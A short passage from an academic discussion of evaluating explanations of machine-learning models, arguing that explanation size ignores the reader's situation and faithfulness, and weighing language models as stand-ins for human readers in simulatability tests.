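Measuring an explanation by its size also leaves out who is reading it and what they are doing. Paleja and colleagues' trees had only four leaves each but were still too much for people who were busy building. Small size isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful either, since Lakkaraju and Bastani's algorithm favored short rules while searching for misleading ones.

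Language models can replace human readers in some tests, as they do in measurements of the normalized simulatability gain. Unlike a count of symbols, their predictions depend on what an explanation means. But a language model doesn't have to do another task, such as building a house, while it reads, and it may be less likely than people to approve a faulty rule. It could therefore make correct predictions from an explanation that people would misunderstand.
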